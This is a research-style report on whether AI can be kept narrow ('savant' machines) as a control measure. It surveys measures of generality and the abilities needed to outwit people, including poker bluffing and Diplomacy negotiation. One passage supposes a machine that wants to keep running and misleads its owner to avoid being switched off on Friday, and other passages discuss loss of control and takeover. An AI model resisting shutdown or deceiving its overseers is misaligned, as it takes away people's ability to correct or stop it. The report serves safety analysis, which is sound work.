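# Keeping AI narrow: can machines be superhuman at calculation yet unable to outwit people?

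## The proposal and the argument for it

One proposal for keeping artificial intelligence (AI) under human control is to build machines that far exceed people at calculation and at processing information, but lack whatever lets a persuasive person get their way. A chess engine, a program that calculates chess moves, is an example. It can beat any person alive at chess but can do nothing else, so it cannot persuade an opponent to resign a winning position or persuade the computer's owner not to switch it off. A persuasive person may be able to do both, even if they are hopeless at chess. The proposal rests on this difference between skill at calculation and skill at persuasion.

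The astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, gave an early statement of the idea in an interview for the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*. The science news site Phys.org also carried the interview, as *Will robots take over the world?* (July 2013). Rees wanted robots to remain "idiot savants", "lacking the capacity to outwit us", however far they surpassed people in calculation. A related idea has since entered policy debate. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls for preventing general and superintelligent AI and building other powerful tools instead. The idea also appears in technical discussion. A commenter on *Bounded AI might be viable*, a LessWrong forum post, described the ideal system as one that needs only to reason very well in a narrow domain and cannot reason well about how to take over the world.

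The proposal is attractive because it does not depend on the machine's goals. Much AI safety research tries to give machines good goals or train them to follow instructions. If that research failed, a capability limit (a deliberate restriction on what a system can do) would still protect people, because owners could switch off a machine that had bad goals but could not outwit them.

### Terms

A narrow system is competent only within a limited range of tasks, however well it performs them, while a general system is competent across most kinds of intellectual task, including unfamiliar ones. Generality therefore depends on how evenly competence is spread across tasks, not how high it is. A pocket calculator is outstanding at arithmetic but narrow, while an ordinary office worker is general despite being outstanding at almost nothing. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial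 Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments; the wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. On that account, the difference between narrow and general is one of degree.

Superintelligence means ability that is both high and broad. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book is titled *Superintelligence*, uses the word for any intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest.

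An agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal. A calculator is not an agent, since it returns an answer and stops. A program that trades shares all day to increase an account balance is an agent, though it may be a very narrow one.

Engineers build today's general AI systems in stages. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, usually on a very broad body of data. For a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, this data is an enormous quantity of text on nearly every subject. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. The broad training comes first, so a firm that wants a program for reviewing contracts will often take a broadly pretrained model and fine-tune it on contracts.

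People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer correct it, redirect it or shut it down, but its actions still affect them. Rees's two co-founders at the Cambridge centre, writing in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence*, feared that people would yield control of the planet to machines that were indifferent to them rather than hostile. They compared people to gorillas, which are dying out mostly because humans run the environment in ways that happen to be bad for gorillas. A blog post from the Science Museum in London describes one way people could lose control, in which a machine "goes rogue", gets into the internet and connected devices, and manipulates the rest of the world from there.

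For this proposal, outwitting people means getting one's way despite their efforts to prevent it, by anticipating, misleading or out-planning them. Being outwitted is only one way people could lose control. They could also hand it over willingly, which a machine's inability to outwit them would not prevent.

### The name

The physician Édouard Séguin, who had emigrated from France to the United States, used the medical phrase "idiot savant" in a paper of 1870. He had in mind people with a general incapacity alongside a musical, mathematical or architectural gift, which he called "the useless protrusion of a single faculty". Much of the literature on autism credits another physician, John Langdon Down, with coining the phrase in 1887, but Dawson (2012), in *The idiot savant story*, found Séguin's earlier use and noted that George Grabham had quoted and disputed him in the *British Medical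 Journal* in 1875. Dawson and the musicologist Straus (2014), in *Idiots Savants, Retarded Savants, Talented Aments, Mono-Savants, Autistic Savants, Just Plain Savants*, know of no use before Séguin's, though neither rules one out.

"Idiot" was then a clinical category but is now an insult, and clinicians now use "savant syndrome", a term from the psychiatrist Darold Treffert. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* applies it to people who have both a developmental condition, such as autism, and a remarkable talent in one or more domains. Straus objects to the newer label as well. He thinks that autistic people's special skills arise because of their autism, not in spite of it, and that the category makes a spectacle of people who are, like everyone else, good at some things and worse at others.

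His cases also show how the metaphor can mislead. Thomas Wiggins, a blind pianist born into slavery in Georgia in 1849, had professional teachers throughout his career and practised hard, yet he was presented on tours of America and Europe as a musical marvel with no training and almost no mind. His managers, Straus writes, had a strong economic interest in exaggerating both the disability and the gift. Another musician whom psychologists classed as a savant, known in their papers as TR, scored 105 on a full intelligence test, slightly above average. Onlookers who saw one exceptional skill were too ready to assume that the person had no other abilities. Anyone who calls a machine an idiot savant can make the same mistake, which could be dangerous.

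This report uses "savant" only for machines, in a sense taken from the physician John Sotos. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) defines a savant as any computing system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in only one or a few domains of interest, and argues that savants in the hands of malicious people are a nearer danger than superintelligence. Sotos gives two examples that differ enormously in complexity: a pocket calculator and a protein-folding predictor, a program that works out the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Some writers call such systems "narrow superintelligence", which Sotos rejects as wordy and as a corruption of Bostrom's term.

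Taken literally, his definition limits only the number of fields in which the machine is far better than people, not how good it is at everything else. A system with superhuman skill in chemistry and ordinary human skill at persuasion would qualify, even though ordinary persuasion is enough to con people. The proposal needs a stricter definition, so "savant" here means a machine that is far better than people in one or a few fields and weak or incapable in the rest.

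### Will stay narrow, or should stay narrow

The proposal is different from a similar-sounding forecast by the AI researcher Alan Bundy. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy (2017) places many kinds of intelligence in a space of many dimensions, rather than on a single ladder that machines are climbing. He argues that AI systems occupy points in this space unlike those of any animal, with very high expertise in very small areas and none elsewhere. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, could not move the pieces on a physical board. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could not play chess. AlphaGo, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go and which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, could only play Go.

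Bundy expected this to last. He predicted that future systems would be "super-intelligent in a narrow area and incredibly dumb everywhere else", and that their areas of competence would slowly widen while the gaps shrank but never closed. He did not think general AI impossible in principle, but decades of work had not solved common-sense reasoning, and he thought cost would also be an obstacle. He borrowed an analogy from Maggie Boden, in which engineers who understand how birds fly could build ever closer copies of a bird at ever greater expense, but aeroplanes already do the job. He therefore expected a "zoo" of diverse machines, each with the intelligence appropriate to its task.

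Rees did not share that forecast. In *Will robots take over the world?* he thought that later this century robots might relate to their surroundings, and to people, as adeptly as humans do, and he expected robots of superhuman intellect within a few centuries. His remark about savants was advice, and it makes sense only because he expected machines to become something else if left to develop. The proposal is needed only if Bundy is wrong and machines won't stay narrow unless somebody makes them.

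Half of Bundy's prediction has held up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, writing in February 2026, find that chatbots still mix superhuman strengths with subhuman deficits, and they expect people to keep an edge in some things for as long as human minds and AI systems are built differently. But they also judge these chatbots to be more general than the standard examples of narrow AI, though arguably still a good deal narrower than people. Their argument is philosophical and doesn't rest on measurements. Even so, a single program that can explain a contract, write software and hold a conversation clearly doesn't fit Bundy's picture of one machine for each narrow job. That part of the forecast failed, and any sense of safety would have depended on it.

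The surviving half is little reassurance, because it matters where a system's gaps are. A chatbot that misreads a picture or cannot tie a shoelace may still be able to persuade people. The philosopher Susan Schneider, on whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build, calls current chatbots "savant systems" because their abilities are uneven. She uses "savant" more broadly than this report does. A system with uneven abilities can still be very broad, and its strengths might lie in exactly the fields the proposal would withhold.

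### Four premises

The case for deliberately building savants can be put as four premises.

1. Outwitting people needs abilities that superhuman calculation does not.
2. A machine without those abilities can still do the work wanted of it.
3. Builders can make such a machine, and can tell that they have.
4. The machine stays that way when people retrain it, connect it to other systems and expose it to competition.

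If all four premises hold, the machine cannot outwit people. The second is not needed for that conclusion, but it is included because owners of a safe machine that does not do the job will want a different one, and may well build it. The argument is also only as strong as the four premises taken together. For illustration, if each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and the chances were independent, all four would hold about 41 per cent of the time. The chances are surely not independent, because if a machine disappoints its users (premise 2), somebody will be tempted to extend it (premise 4).

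The chess engine supports the first premise less clearly than it seems to. Deep Blue could out-plan Kasparov by calculation because the rules of chess fix every legal move in advance and Kasparov had agreed to keep to them. People who are trying to stop a machine have not agreed to any rules. They can lie to it, call in a colleague or cut the power. To get round them, a machine would seem to need a human model, an internal representation of what people believe, want and will do. The first premise therefore depends on whether a machine can be superb at calculation without having such a model, or developing one when it applies enough calculation to enough data about the world.

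Machines that do one valuable thing, such as the protein-folding predictor, already provide a fair amount of evidence for the second premise, though how far that evidence extends is harder to say. The web version of *Keep the Future Human* promises "huge utility" from the systems that would remain if superhuman general AI were ruled out. But those systems include passive "oracles" that are themselves general, and general systems at human level, neither of which are savants. A general system at human level could presumably talk people into things about as well as people can. So part of the promised usefulness comes from machines that the stricter proposal would forbid. Bundy is more explicit about what doing without them would involve. He imagined automation as a coalition of systems, each with one narrowly defined task. People would direct the coalition, notice when a system faced a problem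 it couldn't handle, and deal with the awkward cases. This would keep humans in charge, but they would still have to be paid for the work.

The third premise contains two claims, and the second is the more troublesome. A chess engine is narrow by construction because it can only output moves. To make a language model narrow, builders would have to remove abilities, because pretraining has already given it material on bargaining, flattery and fraud as well as chemistry. They would then have to show that the model lacks those abilities, and failed tests are weak evidence of that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn sceptics who belittle AI that a bizarre failure on one task, or on a small range of tasks, does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. The warning applies equally to a developer who certifies a model as harmless after seeing it fail at persuasion.

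Premise 4 is about what happens after the machine is released, and earlier cases give it some support. IBM set out to adapt Watson for healthcare, publishing, toys and several other fields, and by Bundy's account each version was as narrowly focused as the original. But DeepMind soon used techniques like AlphaGo's to build programs for other board games, which suggests that a method can be much broader than the first machine made with it. The risk from a savant also depends on its field. Rees's co-founders point out in The Conversation that the narrow domains to worry about most are those that set the speed and direction of technology itself, such as programming. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. A program that only writes programs looks like a savant,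 but it could write a general system.

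## What makes a system narrow, and how narrowness is measured

Whether a program that only writes programs counts as narrow depends on how one measures the breadth of its competence separately from its level. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, remark that people easily picture a savant but seldom its opposite, an assistant that can do a very wide range of simple things and nothing difficult. Everyday talk of "intelligence" conflates breadth with level, as do some formal definitions.

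### Intelligence as one number

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns it into a sum. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one example, each round consists of two coin tosses and the agent has to guess the number of heads. If the coins are fair, its best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. The universal intelligence of an agent is

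$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, the rule that produces the observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
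- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight on that environment. It halves with every extra bit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the result, the sum of the agent's weighted rewards over all the environments in $E$.

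There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Deep Blue does badly on this measure. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations and repeats the best one nine times in ten. That program scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

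We would therefore expect a narrow system to have a low total, but we cannot infer a system's breadth from its total. Suppose there were only two environments, each with a weight of 0.25. An agent that earned half the possible reward in both would score 0.25, and so would an agent that earned all of it in one and none in the other.

The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the definition. The choice of weights matters a great deal for measuring the ability to outwit people. A program describing people who are trying to switch off a machine would presumably be enormously long, so that environment would have a weight close to zero. If the machine learned to outwit them, its universal intelligence would hardly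 rise. Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that no program can compute $K$ exactly, so anyone who uses the formula has to approximate it.

### Efficiency in learning

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed an alternative in 2019. He defined intelligence, in the words of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), his reason was that a high test score shows skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. Chollet's definition takes account of what a system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, the range of tasks it faces and how far the new tasks differ from the ones it practised. If a program reaches a given standard at chess after ten million games and a person reaches it after a thousand, they are equally skilled, but the person has learnt far more efficiently.

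This means that anyone who wants to keep machines narrow needs to ask what a machine could learn, rather than what it can already do. A system that is very bad at persuasion today but learns new skills quickly would be a poor candidate for a savant.

Chollet's definition led to a series of tests, the ARC-AGI benchmarks. The third puts a system into 135 unfamiliar interactive environments and compares its efficiency with people's. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains that the scoring squares the ratio of human steps to machine steps, so a machine that needs 100 steps where a person needs 10 scores 1 per cent. At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored under 1 per cent, while the human testers solved every environment. Those scores cover only the models available at the time and don't show what newer ones can do.

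### A measure of breadth

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues set out to measure breadth alone. Their metric starts with a scale of task difficulty, $h$, which in a memory test might be the number of items to remember. The calculation then has four steps.

1. For each difficulty $h$, find the share of tasks that the system solves, $\psi(h)$, which lies between 0 and 1.
2. Add up these shares over all difficulties to get the system's capability, $\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$.
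3. Add them up again, this time multiplying each share by its difficulty: $M=\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$. For a given capability, $M$ is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks.
4. Calculate the spread, $S=\sqrt{2M-\Psi^2}$. Generality is its reciprocal, $\Gamma=1/S$.

The subtraction in the last step works because a system that solves every task up to some difficulty and no task beyond it has an $M$ of exactly $\Psi^2/2$, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. Any other system with the same capability must have solved some harder tasks while failing easier ones, which increases the spread.

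Two hypothetical systems attempt tasks in five fields, each with the same number of tasks at every difficulty. System A solves every task up to difficulty 5 in all five fields. System B solves every task up to difficulty 25 in one field and none in the others, so it solves a fifth of the tasks at each difficulty up to 25.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Level reached, averaged over the five fields | 5 | 5 |
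| Capability, $\Psi$ | 5 | 5 |
| $M$ | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Spread, $S$ | 0 | 10 |
| Generality, $\Gamma$ | infinite | 0.1 |

An average would rank the two systems equally, although A is a weak generalist and B is a savant. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also offer a version of the metric that runs from −1 to +1. If difficulty 25 is the top of the scale, A scores +1 and B scores 0. A system that solved only the hardest tasks, for example all those between difficulties 20 and 25, would score −1.

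Real programs can behave somewhat like B. The paper reanalyses a test in which 48 people and 12 computer programs had to continue or complete series of letters. Two of the programs, which looked for arithmetic progressions, had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed such progressions but failed simple series that followed a different pattern.

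The paper also reports no general tendency for generality to fall as capability rises. Its thirteen comparisons covered people, other animals and machines, and in nine of them the correlation between capability and normalised generality was within 0.2 of zero. The correlations ranged from −0.32 for one set of image-free flower classifiers to 0.92 for an object-recognition test, where the researchers suspect that the set-up produced the high figure. Most of the comparisons stayed within one kind of test, so this is only modest evidence about machines that work across many fields. But it does not support the hope that machines will become narrower by themselves as they get better.

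The generality metric depends heavily on how difficulty is defined. For 419 programs that classify irises by species from their measurements, average normalised generality was 0.75 under one definition and 0.84 under another, and the correlation between generality and capability changed from −0.32 to 0.11. Both definitions were applied to the same task. Comparing chemistry with persuasion would require deciding which chemistry problem is as hard as, for example, persuading a guard to open a door.

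### The grid and the profile

Most policy discussion uses something simpler. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, a grid that classifies systems by their progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine about as able as people at most intellectual tasks. The rows are levels of performance and the columns are "narrow" and "general". As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The two lower levels are "Emerging" and "No AI". AlphaGo is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while the general systems of around 2024 had only reached "Emerging AGI".

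The grid rightly separates level from breadth, but its measure of breadth depends on the level of performance required. As quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), it defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". The same system can therefore be broad at a low threshold and narrow at a high one. System A covers all five fields if the threshold is 5 but none if it is 6. System B covers one field either way.

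Two columns are also too few. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the grid because it treats generality as all or nothing, and that they propose five levels based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses a version of the grid with a middle column, "Broad", for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks in several domains. Chatbots show why a middle column is useful. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the original grid places the systems of the time under emerging AGI, whereas *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* says it places them under competent narrow AI. One of them may have misread the grid, but a finer scale would have made that mistake less likely.

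*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the columns with a profile of scores. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores a machine on ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The paper includes scores for two OpenAI models.

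| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI has released stronger models since, so 57 is probably too low for today's best. The profile of individual scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a machine could score 90 overall and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

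Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with very high speed and no long-term memory would get nine points for its speed, yet it is doubtful that a system unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score that exposes imbalances hidden by an average. For example, if one multiplied GPT-5's ten scores together and took the tenth root, instead of adding them, its total would fall from 57 to zero because it scored zero on one ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and it offers another list of abilities.

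The main problem with using the total to identify a savant is that it gives little weight to the abilities that outwitting people seems to need. In Hendrycks and colleagues' list, theory of mind (working out what other people believe) and planning are two of the five parts of on-the-spot reasoning. A machine could lack both and still score over 90, while another could have both and score much lower. Telling whether a machine is a savant in the strict sense therefore requires looking at those two entries. The list has no separate entry for persuasion.

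### One scale or many

These competing scores reflect a dispute about whether intelligence comes in amounts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the usual view the linear model. It ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent, with narrow AI below people, AGI about level with them and superintelligence above. They find this view in the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected narrow AI to broaden gradually until it became humanlike, and in Bostrom, who wrote of machines reaching a "human baseline" and then passing it.

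Some evidence supports the linear model. Charles Spearman found early in the twentieth century that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, and psychologists have used a general factor, $g$, to describe the pattern ever since. A single scale is also convenient. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI gives each model one score on its capabilities index, about 155 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 144 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

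Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that any such figure depends on an arbitrary choice of tasks and weights. If Model X gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56, an equally plausible Model Y will always give a very different one. They also doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. Seeing the shapes of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. And a test that tracks wider ability in people may not do so in a machine. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but nobody concludes from this alone that they can cope with the world as flexibly as people do.

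Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because machines combine strengths and weaknesses in ways people aren't used to. For example, changes too small for people to see can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture. They cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) suggesting that the programs are responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Critics take such errors as proof that the program understands nothing, but people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody treats those as evidence against human intelligence.

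Schneider's savant category comes out of the same criticism. She uses "hyperintelligence" to cover both superintelligence and savant systems such as today's chatbots. Developers would have to make those chatbots worse at some things to give them a normal human profile. She therefore warns that people who expect machines to become like us before they become superintelligent may be surprised.

The argument against a single scale is persuasive, but it doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. If one system is better than another at everything, it ranks higher however their abilities are weighted. The weights decide the result only when each system is better at something, as with people and present-day machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. But if narrowness is a matter of degree, as they hold, it has no natural boundary,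 and somebody will have to choose one for a policy of keeping AI narrow.

A machine can be worse than people on average and still beat them in the one field where they compete. Because the linear model ranks narrow systems below people, it can make these systems seem easier to control than they are.

### Three cases

A protein-structure predictor is narrow by all of these measures. Its universal intelligence would be tiny, for the same reason as Deep Blue's, and it would score close to zero on the ten human abilities. It belongs in the narrow column of the grid, at a high level. Yet it might have high generality on Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' metric if it were tested only on proteins and solved the easy structures before the hard ones. Calling a system narrow or general therefore means little unless the range of tasks is specified.

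A program that only writes software is harder to classify. Its output is narrow, since it is all code, but that code can play chess, calculate tax or send persuasive emails, so the program's range includes whatever its code can do. In the letter-series test, MagicHaskeller, a system that constructs programs from examples, came close to a typical person in capability and generality, although it was not designed for letter series. On Chollet's definition, a system that can write itself a tool for each unfamiliar task may be acquiring skills very efficiently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat an AI that could carry out all of AI research and development as a separate category from AGI, and note that AI in such categories could arrive before AGI. Software is better seen as a general field with a narrow form of output, so restricting a machine to writing it is a weak limit on the machine's capabilities.

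A language model that fails simple tasks presents the opposite problem, because its mistakes make it look narrower than it is. Consider a System C that solves four-fifths of the tasks at every difficulty up to 25, in all five fields, and fails the rest at random. Its capability is 20, four times that of System B, but its spread is 10 and its generality 0.1, both the same as B's. C's generality is low because it fails some easy tasks, and B's because it fails whole fields. The difference appears only when capability is calculated separately for each field, which gives B 25 in one field and zero in the other four, and C 20 in every field.

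Real language models do not fail at random, but many of them resemble C more than B. C is uneven but not narrow, because if one of the five fields is persuasion, C is good at it, and failing one easy task in five elsewhere does not protect the person it is persuading. Even a superintelligence could be uneven. The diagram Sotos uses to illustrate one shows it surpassing people in only seventeen of twenty domains.

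## What it takes to outwit people

A machine that fails one easy task in five may still be able to talk its owner into something, so identifying a savant means looking directly for the abilities that outwitting requires. Outwitting people means getting one's way despite their opposition, without relying on brute force. A weather program that changes thousands of people's plans has not outwitted anyone, because nobody was trying to stop it. A lorry with failed brakes that gets past a policeman has not outwitted him either, because it got past by force.

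### The parts of outwitting

Suppose an owner plans to switch off a machine on Friday, and the machine's goal is to keep running. To outwit her, it would seem to need five things:

- a human model, so that it can predict, for example, that she will believe her accountant;
- planning across different fields, so that it can combine what it knows about accounts, email and her holiday dates in one plan;
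- knowledge of its own situation, including the fact that it is a program on a computer that she can switch off;
- the ability to mislead her;
- some means of acting, even if it is only an email account.

Two well-known lists of abilities that could make an AI dangerous overlap. Bostrom's 2014 book names six "cognitive superpowers" that would especially help a machine trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, gives them as intelligence amplification (making itself more intelligent), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets three conditions for a dangerous system. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best people at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, political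 strategy or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models represent reasonably accurately what it would gain from having power over people.

The lists correspond roughly as follows.

| Part of outwitting | Nearest of Bostrom's superpowers | Nearest of Carlsmith's conditions |
|---|---|---|
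| Human model | Social manipulation | Strategic awareness |
| Planning across fields | Strategizing | Agentic planning |
| Knowledge of its own situation | None | Strategic awareness |
| Ability to mislead | Social manipulation | Advanced capability, in persuasion |
| Means of acting | Hacking, economic productivity, technology research | Advanced capability, in hacking or engineering |

Bostrom and Carlsmith differ most in how much ability they require. Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, whereas Carlsmith requires more than the best individuals can do. A machine trying to outwit its owner needs much less than either. It only has to outwit her once, and confidence tricksters manage that with ordinary human ability. Carlsmith has not heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient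 for danger, and doubts that one exists. If he is right, a limit strict enough to be safe will also forbid some harmless machines.

### Bluffing by arithmetic

A chess engine can anticipate and out-plan its opponents without knowing anything about them as people because of a mathematical property of such games. Players are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them would gain by being the only one to change strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and neither side has a built-in advantage, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so a program that plays this way doesn't need a model of people. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, with each option equally likely.

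Poker is a harder test because the players hide their cards and bluff. Brown and Sandholm (2019) built Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of the game. The mathematical guarantee no longer applies with six players, so they aimed instead for a program that consistently beat elite professionals.

Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves and using no records of human games. After each simulated hand, the program reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It added the difference to a running total for that alternative, called its counterfactual regret, and chose actions with higher totals more often. Training took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud-computing prices. During real games, the program also searched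 for a better strategy for its current situation.

Bluffing came out of this calculation because it pays. In a simplified example, the pot holds $100 on the last round and a player bets another $100. The opponent has to pay $100 to call (to match the bet and see the cards) and could win $200. Suppose a share $b$ of the player's bets are bluffs, which always lose if the opponent calls, and the rest are strong hands, which always win. The opponent's average gain from calling is

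$$200b-100(1-b)=300b-100$$

This is zero when $b$ is one third. If the player bluffs less than that, the opponent should always fold, and the strong hands earn nothing extra. If the player bluffs more, the opponent should always call, and the bluffs lose money. A program that searches for the most profitable strategy will therefore end up bluffing at about the right rate, though it has no concept of a lie.

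Pluribus applies the same principle to much larger games. It works out how it would act with every hand it could be holding, balances those actions so that its bets reveal little, and only then acts on its real cards. In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Noam Brown, one of its designers, described this as playing unpredictably. Facebook, which helped develop the program, pointed out that a player who always bluffed would be too predictable and would probably lose a lot of money.

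Thirteen professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker took turns playing against the program Pluribus, five at a time, over 10,000 hands. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, or $4.80 if the big blind is $100. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate at this level. Skill is a more likely explanation than luck, but the margin of error was wide, and a program with no advantage would do this well about 3 times in 100. In a second experiment, two professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, and the program again came out ahead. Jason Les, who played in the first experiment, told Hernandez (2019) that playing Pluribus felt "very hopeless".

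Pluribus misled these players without a human model. Its strategy was fixed and didn't adapt to their habits. So a machine can mislead people without a human model, at least where the rules of a game limit how they can respond. But Pluribus can only mislead people who have agreed to play poker with it, and only about its cards.

Brown and Sandholm report that top players lost to programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but learned to beat them with experience. They suggest this happened because the programs' training methods, unlike the best methods for two-player poker, did not guarantee an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent could have exploited. So a machine can be superhuman on average and still have weaknesses that people can find. This is only a little reassuring for a savant's owner, because the players could lose any number of games while they learned, and an owner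 may not get a second try.

### Negotiation needs a model of people

Diplomacy is a board game in which calculation is not enough to win. Seven players compete for territory, and before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs. They can promise each other anything, but no promise is binding, and they all reveal their moves at once. Since few plans succeed without an ally's help, players have to win the trust of people who have good reason to distrust them.

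In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (December 2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced Cicero, a program that plays the full game with people. They explain that self-play, the method behind Pluribus, would not be enough by itself. In a game that involves cooperation, a program that has only played against itself may settle on habits that people find baffling, even with unlimited computing power. They had already seen this with a self-play program that was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy. It did badly in games with several people, even when nobody was allowed to talk, because its play didn't fit what human allies expected.

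The program could calculate superbly but still did badly because it lacked knowledge about people. This is good evidence for the proposal's first premise, that outwitting people requires abilities that superhuman calculation does not.

Cicero learned how people play from records of human games. Its language model first learned from internet text, and the researchers then trained it further on 40,408 games in which players had sent each other nearly 13 million messages.

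1. It predicts what every other player will do, given the position on the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses the best move for itself in the light of those predictions, and picks a move that it would like the player it is talking to to make.
3. The language model turns this pair of planned moves into a message.
4. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would damage it.

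The human model is in the first step. Cicero predicts the behaviour of player $i$ by assuming that the player maximises

$$U_i=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's strategy, the probability of each possible move, and $\pi_{-i}$ is everyone else's strategies. The first term, $u_i$, is how well the player can expect to do in the game. The second term penalizes unusual behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the player's strategy departs from $\tau_i$, the strategy predicted by a model trained to imitate people, given the same conversation. Cicero predicts that the player will do what people usually do after such a conversation when $\lambda$ is large, and whatever has the best expected result when $\lambda$ is small.

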